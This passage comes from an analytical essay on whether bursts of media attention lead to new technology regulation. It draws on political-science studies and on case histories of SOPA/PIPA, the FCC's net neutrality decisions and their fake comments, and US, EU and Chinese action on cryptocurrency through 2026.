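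This is better evidence than Kingdon's interviews that the press can lead, because the pattern appeared across several political systems. But parliamentary questions were an easy test. Vliegenthart and colleagues had expected this result because questions seldom contain anything new for reporters, and they describe asking them as a typical symbolic activity. The opposition parties that react most to the news also usually lack the votes to pass a law. Science, space, technology and communications together made up only about 3 percent of the news and 2 percent of questions.

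Researchers can study timing more closely with social media data. In *Who Leads?*, Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019) collected 651,116 tweets by members of Congress from 2013 and 2014, as well as tweets by samples of the public and by 36 large news outlets. They used software to sort the tweets by subject and tracked 46 political issues daily. Their model used the previous seven days of data to estimate how much attention in one group predicted attention in another.

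Legislators followed their own party's supporters more than they led them, but there was little sign that they followed the general public. The difference was largest for Republican supporters. When an issue's share of these supporters' attention rose by ten percentage points for one day, the model predicted about three extra points of attention from each party in Congress, in total over 15 days. The same rise among legislators predicted only about one extra point from Republican supporters. News outlets, which tended to cover what partisans cared about, often led legislators too.

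Barberá and colleagues call their results descriptive rather than causal. An unexpected disaster or a law that is about to expire can draw the attention of all the groups at once. Tweeting also takes even less effort than holding a hearing. The study shows that legislators often join a conversation that others have started, but not that they go on to write rules about it.

Whether journalists or politicians lead can also depend on the subject. *Who is driving the conversation?* (2024), a study of British politicians and journalists on Twitter, used the same kind of test that Walgrave and colleagues applied to hearings. On COVID-19, journalists' activity helped predict what members of Parliament did over the following week, but members' activity did not help predict what journalists did. On Ukraine, each group's activity helped predict the other's.

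Scandals are a more serious problem for the skeptics because they are not scheduled. *When it Rains, it Pours* (2023), a study of media storms across many outlets, gives the example of the sexual assault accusations against Joe Biden, which led to hundreds of articles. A list of upcoming hearings would not have helped anyone predict the accusations.

One of the 46 issues in the Twitter study was a technology scandal of this kind. In June 2013, newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about surveillance by the US National Security Agency, including its bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The burst of coverage was unscheduled, and it clearly put new pressure on Congress. Yet a bill to end the bulk collection failed in the Senate in November 2014, and Congress passed one only in June 2015, when the legal provision behind the program was expiring. A forecaster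 could have looked up that expiry date from the first week of the scandal, and it was a better guide to when a law would pass than the amount of coverage.

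## The case that attention slows or blocks new rules

Congress took two years to end the bulk collection of phone records, despite the enormous coverage of Snowden's leaks. Some political scientists think that heavy coverage can cause delay. They think a new rule is most likely when a few people who know the subject can bargain with little public attention. A burst of coverage brings in more people who want different things, and it makes concessions more embarrassing. If this is right, a forecaster should sometimes lower the probability of a new rule after a burst.

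### How an audience makes agreement harder

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in 1960 that the losing side in a dispute has a reason to draw in bystanders. A committee chair who already has the votes for a drone bill gains nothing from publicity, but an opponent without the votes might. Suppose the bill only sets safe distances from airports. After a burst of coverage, privacy groups may want limits on cameras, and delivery drivers may want protection for their jobs. Each group sees a different problem with drones, and the chair now has to satisfy them all or explain why the bill doesn't address their concerns.

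In an interview with Grossmann, *How media coverage of Congress limits policymaking*, John Lovett, a political scientist at Wake Forest University, described how this happens inside Congress. When a bill becomes big news, reporters start with the party leaders but soon want more exciting people to quote. Ordinary members then get a chance to promote their own versions of the bill. The leaders first lose control of the public message, and then sometimes of the votes. In 2017, for example, Republicans agreed on repealing the Affordable Care Act but not on how to do it. Moderates and conservatives in the House each pushed their own version, and the effort failed in the Senate.

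Lovett does not think publicity helps ordinary members of Congress pass their bills. "You can stop things in the media," he said, but moving them forward that way is much harder. The 1986 immigration law took three Congresses to pass, while its two main sponsors, one from each party, worked out compromises. By the mid-2000s, a little-known member could build a presidential campaign on immigration.

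In two experiments, Mary Layton Atkinson of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte gave people a description of a Democratic bill to increase school funding, including the Republicans' objections. Some read that the parties were in a heated fight, and others that they were trying to compromise. Those who read about a fight were more likely to think that the lawmaking process was broken. Atkinson found that a bitter debate can turn people against a bill even if they like what it would do and support the party that proposed it.

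Real coverage contains a lot of conflict. Atkinson found that only 3 percent of *New York Times* articles about legislation over thirty years were mainly about policy details. Important laws that passed by slim majorities also got five times as much coverage as those with broad support. Her experiments are good evidence that descriptions of conflict affect opinion, but they don't show how many votes in Congress change as a result.

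### Do heavily covered bills take longer?

In 2012, Wolfe used event history analysis to test whether bills with more media coverage took longer to become law. The analysis covered laws from the 109th Congress (2005–2006) and estimated the chance that a bill would become law at a given moment, provided that it had not already done so.

After Wolfe accounted for other factors, bills with more coverage took longer to pass. When coverage was high, this effect faded over time, so a bill that attracts a lot of attention may be at its greatest disadvantage early on. The effect may fade because the disputes get settled or because people tire of them.

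Wolfe's sample contained only bills that became law. If coverage had doubled the number of bills that passed but added two months to each, the data would show the delay but not the increase in laws. Nor would the data include any bills that failed because of coverage. Wolfe and colleagues later wrote that coverage had affected the speed of the process but not directly the probability of the outcome. A sample without failed bills is poor evidence for the claim about probability.

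The delay might also cause the coverage. In *Lawmaking and News Making*, Van Aelst, Melenhorst and colleagues counted newspaper articles about 603 Dutch laws introduced between 2006 and 2011. Only 22 percent got any coverage. Laws that divided parliament got nearly twice as much as comparable laws that passed unanimously or without a vote. Each additional week a law spent in the legislative process was associated with 0.7 percent more coverage, or about 44 percent over a year. Controversial bills would probably take longer even if no reporter wrote about them, and Wolfe's controls may not have fully removed this difference.

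*Braking for Immigrants?*, a master's thesis (Schuck, 2025), covers 1,595 immigration bills in Congress from 2009 to 2020, including those that failed. Only 24 became law, and 1,509 got no further than a committee. Schuck compared the bills' progress with the time that CNN, Fox News and MSNBC spent on immigration.

General coverage of immigration had no statistically significant relationship with whether bills passed. Coverage that used the phrase "illegal immigration" was associated with a lower chance of passage, by about 0.13 percent for each unit of coverage. Schuck calls this effect small, but the unit appears to be one second, and the average was 490 seconds. If so, average coverage of this kind would cut a bill's chance of passing by roughly half, with a margin of error from about 5 to 70 percent.

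That would be a large effect, but the evidence for it is fragile. The data included only 20 successful bills. Bills that stay active longer also have more time to collect coverage, and one failed bill had the most coverage because it was active for 675 days. A safer conclusion is that the wording of coverage may matter as much as the amount.

The strongest burst in the period Schuck studied followed reports in 2018 that the government was separating migrant children from their parents at the Mexican border. Cable coverage of "family separation" averaged 16 minutes that June, compared with less than 30 seconds in earlier months. President Trump signed an executive order meant to end the practice. Schuck counts five bills on the subject, none of which got past the first stage, and no immigration law passed that year. The president could act without Congress, which lacked the agreement it needed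 to pass a law. But only about 1.5 percent of immigration bills became law in the whole period, so five failures would be expected even without the burst.

### Rules made while few people are watching

Some decisions can be made only when few people are watching. Political scientist Pepper Culpepper calls subjects that few voters follow "quiet politics" and argues that business does best on them. Officials rely on companies' expertise when a subject is technical, and nobody else is paying enough attention to object. Two research teams cited in *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics* (Djourelova and Durante, 2019) found that representatives in Congress were more likely to vote with special interests rather than with their constituents when other events dominated the news.

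Quiet politics can also produce new rules. Companies sometimes want a rule, for instance to replace fifty different state laws or to hinder competitors, and they may get it more easily without publicity. When companies oppose a rule, attention could weaken their advantage. Lavertu gives the example of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which imposed many new rules on banks after the financial crisis. Public anger helped Democrats pass it against a well-organized industry. So the effect of a burst of attention depends partly on which side was winning before it began.

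Djourelova and Durante studied whether presidents time executive orders to avoid attention. They compared the dates of orders signed from 1979 to 2016 with the evening television news. Much like Eisensee and Strömberg, they measured competing news by the time given to each day's top three stories, but they left out stories about the orders.

Presidents were more likely to sign executive orders just before days with other major news, but only when the opposing party controlled Congress. Five more minutes of coverage for the next day's top stories were associated with a 2.3-percentage-point rise in the chance of an order, from a baseline of 10 percent. The pattern was clearest for orders on subjects that the president and Congress disagreed about. It appeared only around predictable news, such as sports and campaign events, and not around earthquakes or terrorist attacks, which suggests that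 presidents or their staff chose the dates deliberately.

This is good evidence that presidents expect coverage of a controversial order to hurt them. The likely reason is that reporters quote critics in Congress. Under divided government, coverage of executive orders was associated with lower presidential approval. But choosing a quiet news day may move a signature by only a few days. It has little effect on whether an order appears within a year, and the study does not show that a burst of coverage about a subject stops presidents from issuing orders on it.

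### How a protest stopped SOPA and PIPA

The best-known technology bills to fail during a burst of attention are the House's Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and the Senate's PROTECT IP Act (PIPA), which Congress was considering in January 2012. Both were meant to stop foreign websites from distributing pirated films, music and other goods. Abrams (2012), in *Senate leader Reid postpones vote on anti-piracy bill*, reported that the Senate bill would let the Justice Department and copyright holders seek court orders against such sites. Advertising networks and payment companies would have to stop doing business with the sites, and search engines would have to stop linking to them. The entertainment industry strongly supported the bills, but internet companies said they would lead to censorship.

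Senator Patrick Leahy had introduced PIPA in May 2011. According to the ACLU's *The Internet Goes Dark*, Senator Ron Wyden then placed a hold on it, which is a notice that he would object if the leadership tried to bring the bill to the floor. Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, scheduled a vote for January 24, 2012, to get past the hold, which required 60 of the 100 senators. A week before the protest, it looked as if he might have the votes.

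On January 18, the English-language Wikipedia replaced its articles for 24 hours with a black page about the bills. Other websites, including Reddit and Google, joined the protest in various ways. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikipedia blackout affirms overwhelming support for free and open Internet* (2012) reported that 162 million people had seen the page. The Signpost (2012), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, gave 162 million as the number of views, which is probably more accurate because one person could open the page repeatedly. More than 8 million people used Wikipedia to look up their representatives' contact details, and the Senate's website could not handle the number of people trying to use its contact forms. By the end of the week, more than 7 million people had signed Google's petition.

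Members of Congress changed their positions within hours. ABC News' *Amid Internet Blackouts, Support for Anti-Piracy Bills Dwindling in Congress?* (2012) reported that Marco Rubio, a co-sponsor of PIPA, withdrew his support in a Facebook post that morning. *Blackout Wednesday wrapup #3*, by the blogger sj (2012), listed Roy Blunt, John Boozman, Orrin Hatch, Jim Inhofe and Lisa Murkowski as other senators who went from support to opposition. Four more former supporters asked for a delay. The nonprofit newsroom ProPublica kept a count of both chambers. Its *SOPA Opera Update* showed that by the end of the day at least 70 more members had come out strongly against the bills and nobody had newly announced support.

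By Thursday evening, declared opponents in Congress had risen from 31 to 122 and supporters had fallen from 80 to 63, according to Neowin's *SOPA opposition in Congress grows to 122 members*. Supporters in the Senate still outnumbered opponents 37 to 22, but the protest had made it unlikely that PIPA would get the 60 votes it needed under the Senate's rules.

Earlier in the week, Reid had insisted that the vote would go ahead (The Washington Times, 2012). On Friday, two days after the blackout, he postponed it "in light of recent events." Lamar Smith, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, then put off further work on SOPA until there was "wider agreement on a solution." Reid still hoped for a compromise within weeks, but neither bill reached a floor vote.

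A forecaster who took the rise in coverage as a sign that Congress was about to regulate piracy would have been badly wrong. Reading the stories would have helped, because they were mostly about opposition to the bills. But this burst was unusual because opponents deliberately created much of it and told readers how to contact Congress. Benkler, Roberts and colleagues (2013), in *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere*, collected 9,757 stories about the bills and an earlier version of them, dating back to September 2010. Small technology news sites, advocacy groups and individuals did much of the early work, and traditional news outlets amplified it later. The opponents also included large companies with money at stake. The case shows that a well-organized protest can stop a bill very quickly, but not that news coverage alone would have done so. It is also famous because the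 bills failed, just as the *Exxon Valdez* spill is famous because a law followed.

### Slowing a bill and starting one

People who think that bursts open policy windows can reasonably reply to much of this evidence that coverage can slow a bill only after somebody has introduced it, and that the bill might not exist without earlier coverage of the problem. Suppose coverage of a drone accident leads a senator to introduce a bill she would otherwise have held back, and heavy coverage then stretches its passage from ten months to fourteen. Wolfe's method would record a slow bill, although the burst was the reason for the law.

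Atkinson partly agrees. She thinks drawing attention to a problem is a good strategy, because reporters often cover problems factually, which can persuade people that something should be done. But once politicians propose solutions, coverage turns to the fight between them, and the people who first drew attention to the problem cannot control which solution gets attached to it. This could explain why Walgrave and colleagues found that coverage was associated with more hearings, which usually come early, while Wolfe found slower passage later on.

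A forecaster can apply this distinction by checking whether a burst is about a problem or a bill. Coverage of the second 737 Max crash was about a dangerous aircraft, while coverage of SOPA was about a bill. However, coverage of a problem often turns into coverage of a bill. After the Sandy Hook shooting, reporters were soon writing about gun bills as well as the shooting.

The reply also does not help much with short deadlines. If a forecast predicts a law within a year and Congress takes fourteen months to pass it, the forecast counts as a false alarm, even if the burst led to the law. Coverage may also often have little effect either way. Melenhorst, in *The Media's Role in Lawmaking*, studied a Dutch law for which media influence seemed especially likely. Coverage entered the debate, but politicians mainly used it to support positions they already held.

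### Where the three views disagree

The views differ on four points that a forecaster can check: what kind of action follows a burst, how soon it comes, how long the chance of action stays above the base rate, and by how much. More than one view could be right, since a burst might speed up an agency's order but delay a statute on the same subject.

| Point in dispute | Bursts open policy windows | News follows government | Attention slows or blocks rules |
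|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of action follows? | Hearings, and binding rules where a draft is ready | Whatever officials had already planned | Hearings and statements, but fewer statutes |
| How soon? | Within weeks or months, while officials are still paying attention | On the planned date, often soon after the burst begins | Later than without the burst, if at all |
| How long does the chance last? | Until attention moves elsewhere | As long as the decision stays on the official schedule | It may improve once coverage dies down |
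| How far does it exceed the base rate? | By a wide margin | By a useful margin for people who don't know the schedule, but hardly at all for those who do | Not at all for statutes, and it may be lower |

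## What agencies did after bursts: net neutrality and cryptocurrency

If bursts of media attention open policy windows, the effect should be easy to see at agencies. An agency can adopt a binding rule without Congress if an existing statute gives it the power, and at some agencies three people can approve one. If bursts rarely change what agencies do, Congress is unlikely to respond with statutes much more often.

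The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone, cable and broadcasting companies, made decisions on net neutrality during two large surges of public attention, in 2014 and 2017. Cryptocurrency had bursts of attention in 2019, when Facebook announced a currency, and in 2022, when the exchange FTX collapsed.

### What the FCC was deciding

Net neutrality is the principle that an internet provider should treat all lawful websites and apps alike. Without it, a cable company with its own television service could slow down Netflix. According to the legal news site JD Supra, the rules the FCC adopted in 2015 banned providers from blocking or slowing lawful content and from giving websites priority in return for payment.

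Whether the FCC may impose such rules depends on how it classifies internet access. *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), an opinion of the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, explains that a "telecommunications service" carries data without changing it, while an "information service" manipulates data. Of the two, only a telecommunications service makes its provider a common carrier, which has to serve everyone on fair terms, as a railroad does. For almost two decades after Congress created these categories in 1996, the FCC classified internet access as an information service. In 2010, it tried to impose net neutrality without changing that classification. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., threw out most of that attempt in January 2014 because the FCC could impose net neutrality rules of that kind only on common carriers.

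The FCC normally makes rules through a procedure called notice and comment. It publishes a proposal with its reasons, and anyone can send in a comment before a deadline. The commissioners then vote on a final version, and the FCC has to respond to the important objections. It can adopt a rule that most of the comments oppose, but a court can strike the rule down if it is arbitrary or goes beyond what the statute allows. The FCC has five commissioners, and no more than three can be from one party. Because the president nominates them and picks the chair, the president's party usually gets a majority, though sometimes only after a long delay.

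### The 2014 surge

The court's ruling left the country without enforceable net neutrality rules. The next month, Tom Wheeler, the FCC's Democratic chairman, said he would replace them. On May 15, 2014, the commissioners voted 3–2 to seek public comment on a proposal that would have let internet providers sell websites faster delivery on "commercially reasonable" terms, though they also asked whether the FCC should treat providers as common carriers.

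On June 1, the comedian John Oliver spent 13 minutes of his HBO program on the proposal and told viewers how to object. The FCC's comment system struggled with the traffic the next day, and the proceeding eventually drew nearly 4 million comments. The flood of comments came with plenty of news coverage, though the two are different because advocacy groups can organize comments. By the FCC's own description, in the Benton Institute's *FCC Adopts Strong, Sustainable Rules To Protect The Open Internet*, the "overwhelming majority" of commenters wanted fast, fair and open networks. President Obama publicly asked for common-carrier rules on November 10.

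The commissioners adopted the rules on February 26, 2015, again by 3–2. Most took effect on June 12, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Landmark Open Internet Order Released by FCC* (2015). The lead time from Oliver's program to the vote was 270 days, or about nine months.

Some new rule was likely even without the program. The FCC had published its proposal 17 days earlier, in response to a January court decision, so those dates alone are not enough to conclude that the program opened a policy window. The FCC also had reasons to act that were unrelated to television. The new rules covered mobile internet as well, and according to FCC figures reported by Alabama Public Radio (2015), the number of American devices that could use high-speed LTE data networks had grown from 70,000 to more than 127 million in five years.

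It is less clear that the rule would have been as strict. The same three Democrats held the majority in May and in February, so party control can't explain why the final rule banned deals that the proposal would have allowed. On the day of the vote, Wheeler said, "We listened. We learned. And we adjusted our approach." He credited the comments above all and mentioned the president only in passing. But the FCC is supposed to be independent of the White House, so its chairman had good reason to say that 4 million citizens had persuaded him, which makes his account weaker evidence. The court's ruling also gave the FCC a reason to choose common-carrier status, the safest legal basis for a strict rule. The comments could still have mattered by influencing the president, who might not have spoken up on an obscure telecommunications question if nobody had been talking about it.

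### The 2017 surge and the fake comments

Two Republican commissioners, Ajit Pai and Michael O'Rielly, dissented from the FCC's order, *Protecting and Promoting the Open Internet* (2015). President Trump made Pai chairman in January 2017, and Pai "moved fast to rescind the rules" (Fortune, 2017). He announced his plan on April 26.

On May 7, 2017, Oliver again asked his viewers to object. The FCC published the proposal later that month and received more than 22 million comments, over five times as many as in 2014. On December 14, 221 days after the program, the commissioners voted 3–2 to repeal the 2015 rules. The repeal took effect in June 2018, after the rules had lasted almost exactly three years.

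In 2021, the office of New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, gives the breakdown:

- An industry group, Broadband for America, paid for a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million comments in favor of repeal.
- A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million against it.
- Another 1.6 million against it came from a source that investigators could not identify, many of them with addresses outside the United States.

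The industry campaign cost $4.2 million, or about 50 cents a comment. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that Broadband for America hired six companies that collect consumers' details for marketing to offer people prizes, such as gift cards, for taking part. Instead, the companies made up responses and signed them with real people's names. One used details stolen in a data breach and posted online. Three of the companies agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties, but the investigators found no evidence that the broadband providers had known about the fraud.

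Slightly more of the fake comments opposed the repeal than supported it, so the fraud did not give the industry a lead in the raw count. Without the 18 million fake comments, roughly 4 million remain, about as many as in the whole 2014 proceeding. The apparent fivefold rise in public interest may therefore not have happened.

According to internal documents, the industry wanted the comments to give Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The campaigners expected him to repeal the rules and wanted the decision to look popular. This is the most useful finding for a forecaster because it is a particularly clear example of attention following a government plan. The industry paid for its share of the surge after Pai had announced what he meant to do.

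However, Jeff Kao, a data scientist who analyzed the comments before the vote, thought it highly likely that more than 99 percent of the truly unique ones favored keeping the rules. By then, Fortune was reporting evidence of fakes on both sides and the FCC's refusal to cooperate with New York's investigation. Aaron Pressman argued in the magazine that discrediting the comment system would help the industry. That seems right, because commissioners face fewer consequences for ignoring the count when nobody trusts it.

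The public objections may have had more effect on state governments than on the federal government. Washington State enacted a net neutrality law in March 2018, less than three months after the vote, and California followed in September. Both states had Democratic governors and legislatures, which might have responded to the repeal even without the coverage, so it is hard to tell how much the burst contributed. But a forecast of the FCC's actions alone would have missed both laws.

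### Restoring the rules without a surge

Many people expected the FCC to bring the rules back after President Biden took office in 2021, but it was deadlocked, with two members from each party and an empty seat, until the Senate confirmed a third Democrat, Anna Gomez, in September 2023. The chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, announced a new proposal that month, and on April 25, 2024, the commissioners voted 3–2 to restore common-carrier rules. The proceeding attracted nothing like the surges of 2014 and 2017.

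The restored rules never took effect. The Sixth Circuit suspended them on August 1, 2024, and struck them down on January 2, 2025. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., had relied on it to uphold both the 2015 rules and their repeal, although the two rested on opposite readings of the same words. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, so the Sixth Circuit decided for itself what the statute meant and held that internet access is an information service. The FCC now generally has no direct role in regulating broadband unless Congress gives it one (Inside Global Tech, 2025). The state laws remain in effect, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality*.

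| Proceeding | Comments | FCC majority | Decision | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | Nearly 4 million, mostly for strict rules | Democratic | 3–2 to adopt | In force for three years |
| 2017 | Over 22 million, nearly 18 million of them fake | Republican | 3–2 to repeal | Still in force |
| 2023–24 | Far fewer | Democratic | 3–2 to restore | Never took effect |

The number of comments did not predict these decisions. The largest surge came before the FCC voted to repeal rules that most genuine commenters wanted to keep, and the FCC restored the rules when hardly anyone was paying attention. The party majority predicted all three decisions, and the 2010 rules fit the same pattern, since Democrats passed them 3–2. Four decisions are a small sample, but anyone could have used the public dissents of 2015 to forecast the repeal as soon as Trump won the election in November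 2016, six months before Oliver's second program.

Party control did not indicate how strict the 2015 rules would be, how long the empty seat would delay the 2024 rules, or what the courts would do. Someone relying on it could have correctly forecast that the FCC would vote to restore net neutrality by the end of 2024, but wrongly forecast that providers would have to obey the restored rules by then.

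### Libra and Europe's crypto law

Cryptocurrencies are digital tokens whose ownership is recorded on a ledger that many computers share, rather than on a bank's books. On June 18, 2019, Facebook announced Libra, a planned "stablecoin", which is a cryptocurrency designed to hold a steady value. Facebook and its partners would back it with a reserve of bank deposits and government debt. Unlike Bitcoin, which was ten years old by then, Libra would start with more than two billion potential users, the people already using Facebook.

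On the day Facebook announced Libra, France's finance minister said it must not become a sovereign currency, and Maxine Waters, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, asked Facebook to stop work on it. The Senate held a hearing four weeks later, on July 16, and the House held one the next day. This fits the idea that a strong signal quickly overcomes the friction that usually slows Congress.

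Congress passed no law on Libra, and no federal agency issued a rule or order against it, so a forecast of binding American action within a year would have been a false alarm. But Libra never launched. PayPal left the project in early October, and Visa and Mastercard followed a week later, after two senators warned them about extra scrutiny. The organizers changed the currency's name and scaled back the design. In January 2022 they sold what was left, saying that talks with federal regulators had made it clear that the project could not go ahead. Regulators can sometimes stop a product by not approving it. That doesn't count as a binding action, but it may matter as much as a rule to a company deciding whether to invest.

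The European Union did write a law, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA). The European Commission proposed it on September 24, 2020, 15 months after the Libra announcement. Its strictest requirements are for stablecoins that grow very large, as European officials had feared Facebook's would. The EU adopted MiCA on May 31, 2023, almost four years after the announcement. The stablecoin rules began to apply in June 2024, more than two years after the Libra project ended, and most of the other rules began to apply that December. MiCA is still in force.

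Libra probably made the law stricter and more urgent, but work on it had already begun. In 2018, the Commission asked the EU's banking and markets supervisors whether existing law covered cryptocurrencies. They replied in January 2019 that it left gaps that might need European rules. Similarly, in the United States in 2014, officials had already begun a process when a burst of attention affected its outcome.

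It is also easy to credit MiCA to the wrong burst of media attention. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on it in June 2022, when FTX still looked successful. Parliament approved it in April 2023, five months after FTX collapsed, and many commentators at the time treated it as Europe's response to the collapse.

### China's ban

China went much further, without waiting for public pressure. It barred banks from handling bitcoin transactions in 2013. In 2017, it banned raising money by selling new tokens and made the country's crypto exchanges close. On May 21, 2021, about five weeks after bitcoin's price reached a record, a committee under a vice premier announced a crackdown on bitcoin mining and trading. Miners run the computers that maintain the ledger, and most of the world's bitcoin mining had been taking place in China. On September 24, the central bank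 and nine other authorities declared all business activity involving cryptocurrencies illegal.

That was 126 days after the May statement, much faster than MiCA and without anything comparable to notice and comment. International coverage of cryptocurrency was heavy in the spring of 2021, because of prices and because Tesla had started and then stopped accepting bitcoin. A simple count of articles would have given a correct warning for China, but it would have given the same warning for the United States, which imposed no such ban. Coverage of the Chinese measures mostly reported what the authorities had just announced, and the May 21 statement was a far better signal than the volume of news. The government's motives probably included financial risk, electricity use and money leaving the country, which had worried officials for years.

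In a country where the government controls the press, heavy domestic coverage may be part of a campaign that officials have already decided on. That coverage could be excellent evidence that action is coming, even though journalists have little power to cause it.

### FTX and the lawsuits of 2023

FTX was one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges. On November 2, 2022, the news site CoinDesk reported on the weak finances of a trading firm with the same owner, Sam Bankman-Fried. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and on November 11, FTX filed for bankruptcy with about $8 billion of it missing. The collapse is the strongest candidate for a focusing event in the history of cryptocurrency.

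A Senate committee held a hearing on December 1. The first binding American action came on December 13, 32 days after the bankruptcy, when federal prosecutors, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) charged Bankman-Fried with fraud. The SEC oversees stocks and other investments, and the CFTC oversees markets in contracts such as oil futures. A jury convicted him in November 2023. All of this happened very quickly, but it required no new policy on cryptocurrency, since taking customers' money was already a crime. Prosecutors would probably have brought the case with much less publicity.

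The SEC's cases against other companies are a better test. Its chair, Gary Gensler, thought that most crypto tokens were securities, like shares in a company, and that the exchanges trading them therefore had to register with the SEC. The companies replied that the old definition of a security didn't fit and that the agency should write new rules instead of suing. In February 2023, the exchange Kraken paid $30 million to settle charges over one of its services. The SEC sued Binance, the world's largest exchange, on June 5 and Coinbase, the largest American one, on June 6, about seven months after FTX's bankruptcy.

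The SEC's wave of crypto enforcement came after FTX collapsed, but the agency had been moving in this direction for some time. It had sued the crypto company Ripple in December 2020, and in May 2022, six months before the collapse, it announced that it would nearly double the size of its crypto enforcement unit. Coinbase disclosed that summer that the SEC was investigating it. The collapse may have made the agency bolder or quicker, since no regulator wanted to miss the next one. But a forecaster who knew about the investigations and the new staff would already have expected major lawsuits.

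The SEC dropped the Coinbase case in February 2025, after less than 21 months, and the Binance case that May, after almost two years. No court had finally ruled against the agency in either case. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) describes the SEC's approach under Biden as aggressive and says that it "changed radically" under Trump, whose SEC chairman, Paul Atkins, used to advise the industry. An enforcement case is the quickest binding action an agency can take, but the agency's next leaders can end it without notice or comment.

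The scandal seems to have hurt a bill that was ready. In August 2022, the leaders of the Senate Agriculture Committee had introduced legislation to give the CFTC power over trading in bitcoin and similar tokens. The bill had sponsors from both parties, and the scandal had drawn attention to exactly the kind of problem it addressed, which should have been a promising combination by Kingdon's account. But the bill's best-known supporter was Bankman-Fried, who had lobbied for it energetically, and opponents had already complained that it favored his company. It never reached a floor vote and expired in January 2023. A forecaster who looks for a finished draft should also check who has been promoting it.

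### The law that came after FTX

Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first major cryptocurrency law passed by Congress, on July 18, 2025, two years and eight months after FTX's bankruptcy. It requires companies that issue stablecoins to back them fully with cash, short-term government debt or similar assets and to publish what they hold. The law would not have prevented the FTX fraud, because it regulates stablecoin issuers rather than exchanges that hold customers' money.

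The industry had wanted a law like this one, partly because it would make banks and shops more comfortable with stablecoins. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reports that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said the law took a "light-touch approach". Trump had courted crypto donors during the 2024 campaign and asked Congress for the bill after taking office, and it became law almost six months into his term. His election explains the timing much better than a scandal from 2022 does, and it would have given a forecaster about eight months' warning.

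Even so, the bill stalled at first. American Banker's *Stablecoin bill fails procedural vote as Democrats back out* reported that an attempt to begin debate in the Senate got only 48 of the 60 votes it needed. Democrats were increasingly worried about the Trump family's own crypto businesses. But several said they still wanted a stablecoin law, and the Senate voted to go ahead eleven days later.

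The industry's more ambitious bill, the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, has not recovered in the same way. It would divide oversight of cryptocurrency between the SEC and the CFTC and give most of it to the CFTC. NPR reports that critics saw this as a way to escape strict supervision, because the CFTC is far smaller. Supporters answered that any clear law would be better than rules that change with the president. The idea of relying on the CFTC still had support despite its association with Bankman-Fried, and the timing was now better.

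The House passed its version of the CLARITY Act in July 2025. The crypto industry had nearly $200 million to spend on the 2026 elections, according to Fortune (2026), but Long (2026) reported that banks were fighting a provision on rewards for people who hold stablecoins, fearing that customers would move their deposits. According to the law firm Steptoe, the bill cleared the Senate Banking Committee on May 14, 2026, and then stalled for months, mainly over those rewards and over ethics rules. On September 15, it got 49 votes in the Senate, 11 short of the 60 it needed. All Democrats who voted and four Republicans opposed it. EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026) points out that this vote was on whether to take up the bill, so senators never voted on its contents.

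The bill will expire on January 3, 2027, unless the Senate passes it before then. In mid-November, Daodu (2026) wrote in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* that passage was unlikely. Democrats had just won control of both chambers starting in January, and House Democrats were reportedly discussing a broader bill of their own.

In August 2026, the SEC proposed crypto rules without waiting for Congress. According to *Atkins* (Randall, 2026), the rules would create two exemptions from registration for some crypto issuers and a safe harbor, a set of conditions under which a token would not count as a security. If the SEC adopts them, they will be binding regulation, but they will mostly loosen the requirements the SEC tried to enforce under Gensler.

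### How soon, and in which direction

How quickly officials acted depended mainly on how much of the work they had already done. Congress arranged hearings on Libra in four weeks, and prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried in less than five. The FCC took seven to nine months to finish a rule after each of Oliver's programs, but in both years the chairman had announced his plans before the program aired. New legislation took nearly three years after FTX and nearly four after Libra. These cases give no evidence that a burst alone can get an agency from no plan to a finished rule within a year.

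Suppose a forecaster had predicted, at the start of each of the four American bursts, that Congress or a federal agency would tighten regulation of the technology through a new statute or rule within twelve months. The prediction would have been right for the 2014 burst and wrong for those in 2017, 2019 and 2022. If enforcement cases also counted, it would have been right for 2022 too, although some of the lawsuits were probably coming anyway. These episodes can't give a reliable success rate because they are among the most famous in technology policy, but their fame should, if anything, have made a new rule more likely.

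The direction of agency action was easier to forecast than its timing. The FCC adopted or removed net neutrality rules according to which party held the majority, and the SEC sued or dropped its suits according to who had appointed its chair. Public outrage at FTX did not stop the next administration from writing policy that much of the industry liked, and millions of genuine comments did not stop the FCC from repealing its net neutrality rules. It therefore makes sense to forecast whether an agency will act separately from whether it will tighten or loosen the rules, and to start the second forecast with who the agency's voting members are.

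The SEC's proposal is a current example. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, which makes an industry-friendly statute less likely, but Trump's appointees will still run the agency. The new Congress could vote to overturn the SEC's rules, but Trump could veto that. Another crypto scandal in the spring would probably lead to hearings within weeks, but the SEC would probably keep loosening its rules unless a court intervened.

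## What Congress did after the social media hearings

Congress is a harder test than an agency for the idea that bursts of media attention open policy windows. Since 2018, Congress has held hearings after each of several large bursts of bad news about social media companies, and members of both parties have said they wanted new laws. But lawmakers had quietly prepared the law that most threatened a social media company, the TikTok law of 2024.

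### Cambridge Analytica and the missing privacy law

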